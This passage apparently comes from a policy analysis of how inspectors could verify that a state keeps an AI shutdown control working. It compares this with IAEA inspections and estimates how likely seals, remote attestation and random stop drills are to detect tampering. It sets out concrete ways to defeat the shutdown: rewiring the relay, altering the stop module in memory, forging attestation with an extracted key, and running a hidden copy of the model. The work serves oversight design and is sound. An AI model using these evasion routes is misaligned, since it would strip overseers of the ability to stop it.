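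Even the 9% figure holds only if the host gets no warning. States that accept the IAEA's stronger inspection agreements generally have to admit inspectors to declared sites at two hours' notice. Two hours is little time to hide a room full of centrifuges, but a host could easily restore a software control before the inspectors arrived, so they would almost never find it disabled.

The host in this example could avoid a shutdown in at least four ways. An electrician could rewire the power relay. An engineer could replace the stop module and restart the servers, or alter the module in memory while they were running. The company could also leave the control alone and run a copy of the model on machines the control does not reach.

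Continuous records would help most with the relay. An electronic seal and a camera on its cabinet would let the inspector discover the rewiring weeks later, so the timing of the visits would hardly matter. Network taps would add little, because an idle stop module sends no traffic. Both ways of tampering with the software would still be possible, as would running a copy elsewhere.

Remote attestation would expose a replaced stop module if the chip measured that module. Requests for reports would have to be automatic and frequent, because 12 random requests a year would be no more likely than 12 visits to fall within the three days. One request a minute would reveal the change soon after the restart. A state could still evade detection by extracting the chip's key and forging the reports, or by altering the module in memory.

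A drill could catch that alteration, because the servers would fail to stop. Suppose that about once a day, without warning, the inspector stops one of the data centre's 50 groups of servers for an hour, choosing the time and the group at random. If the host has disabled the control on every group, any drill would reveal it, and the chance of at least one drill during the three days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. The drills would use less than 0.1% of the site's computing capacity. But if the host has disabled the control on only one group, the chance of catching it falls to about 6%, and one group might be enough to keep a dangerous agent running.

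Cankaya points out that a host can rehearse an attack in secret on a replica of the inspector's equipment, but must then get past every layer of defence at once. With all these safeguards in place, the host would have to alter running software on a few servers, without opening a cabinet or restarting a machine, and hope that no drill reached them, which is much harder than waiting for an inspector to leave. But the extra equipment would produce more false alarms, which the host could use as an excuse.

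Running a copy of the AI elsewhere would still evade the shutdown mechanism. The seal would be intact, the attestation reports correct and every drill successful, while the copy ran in a building the inspector didn't know about. Inspectors might find it by counting chips, by questioning employees or through a tip. Nuclear inspectors have depended heavily on tips. Baker counted four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear sites. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it used special powers granted by the UN Security Council after the country lost a war.
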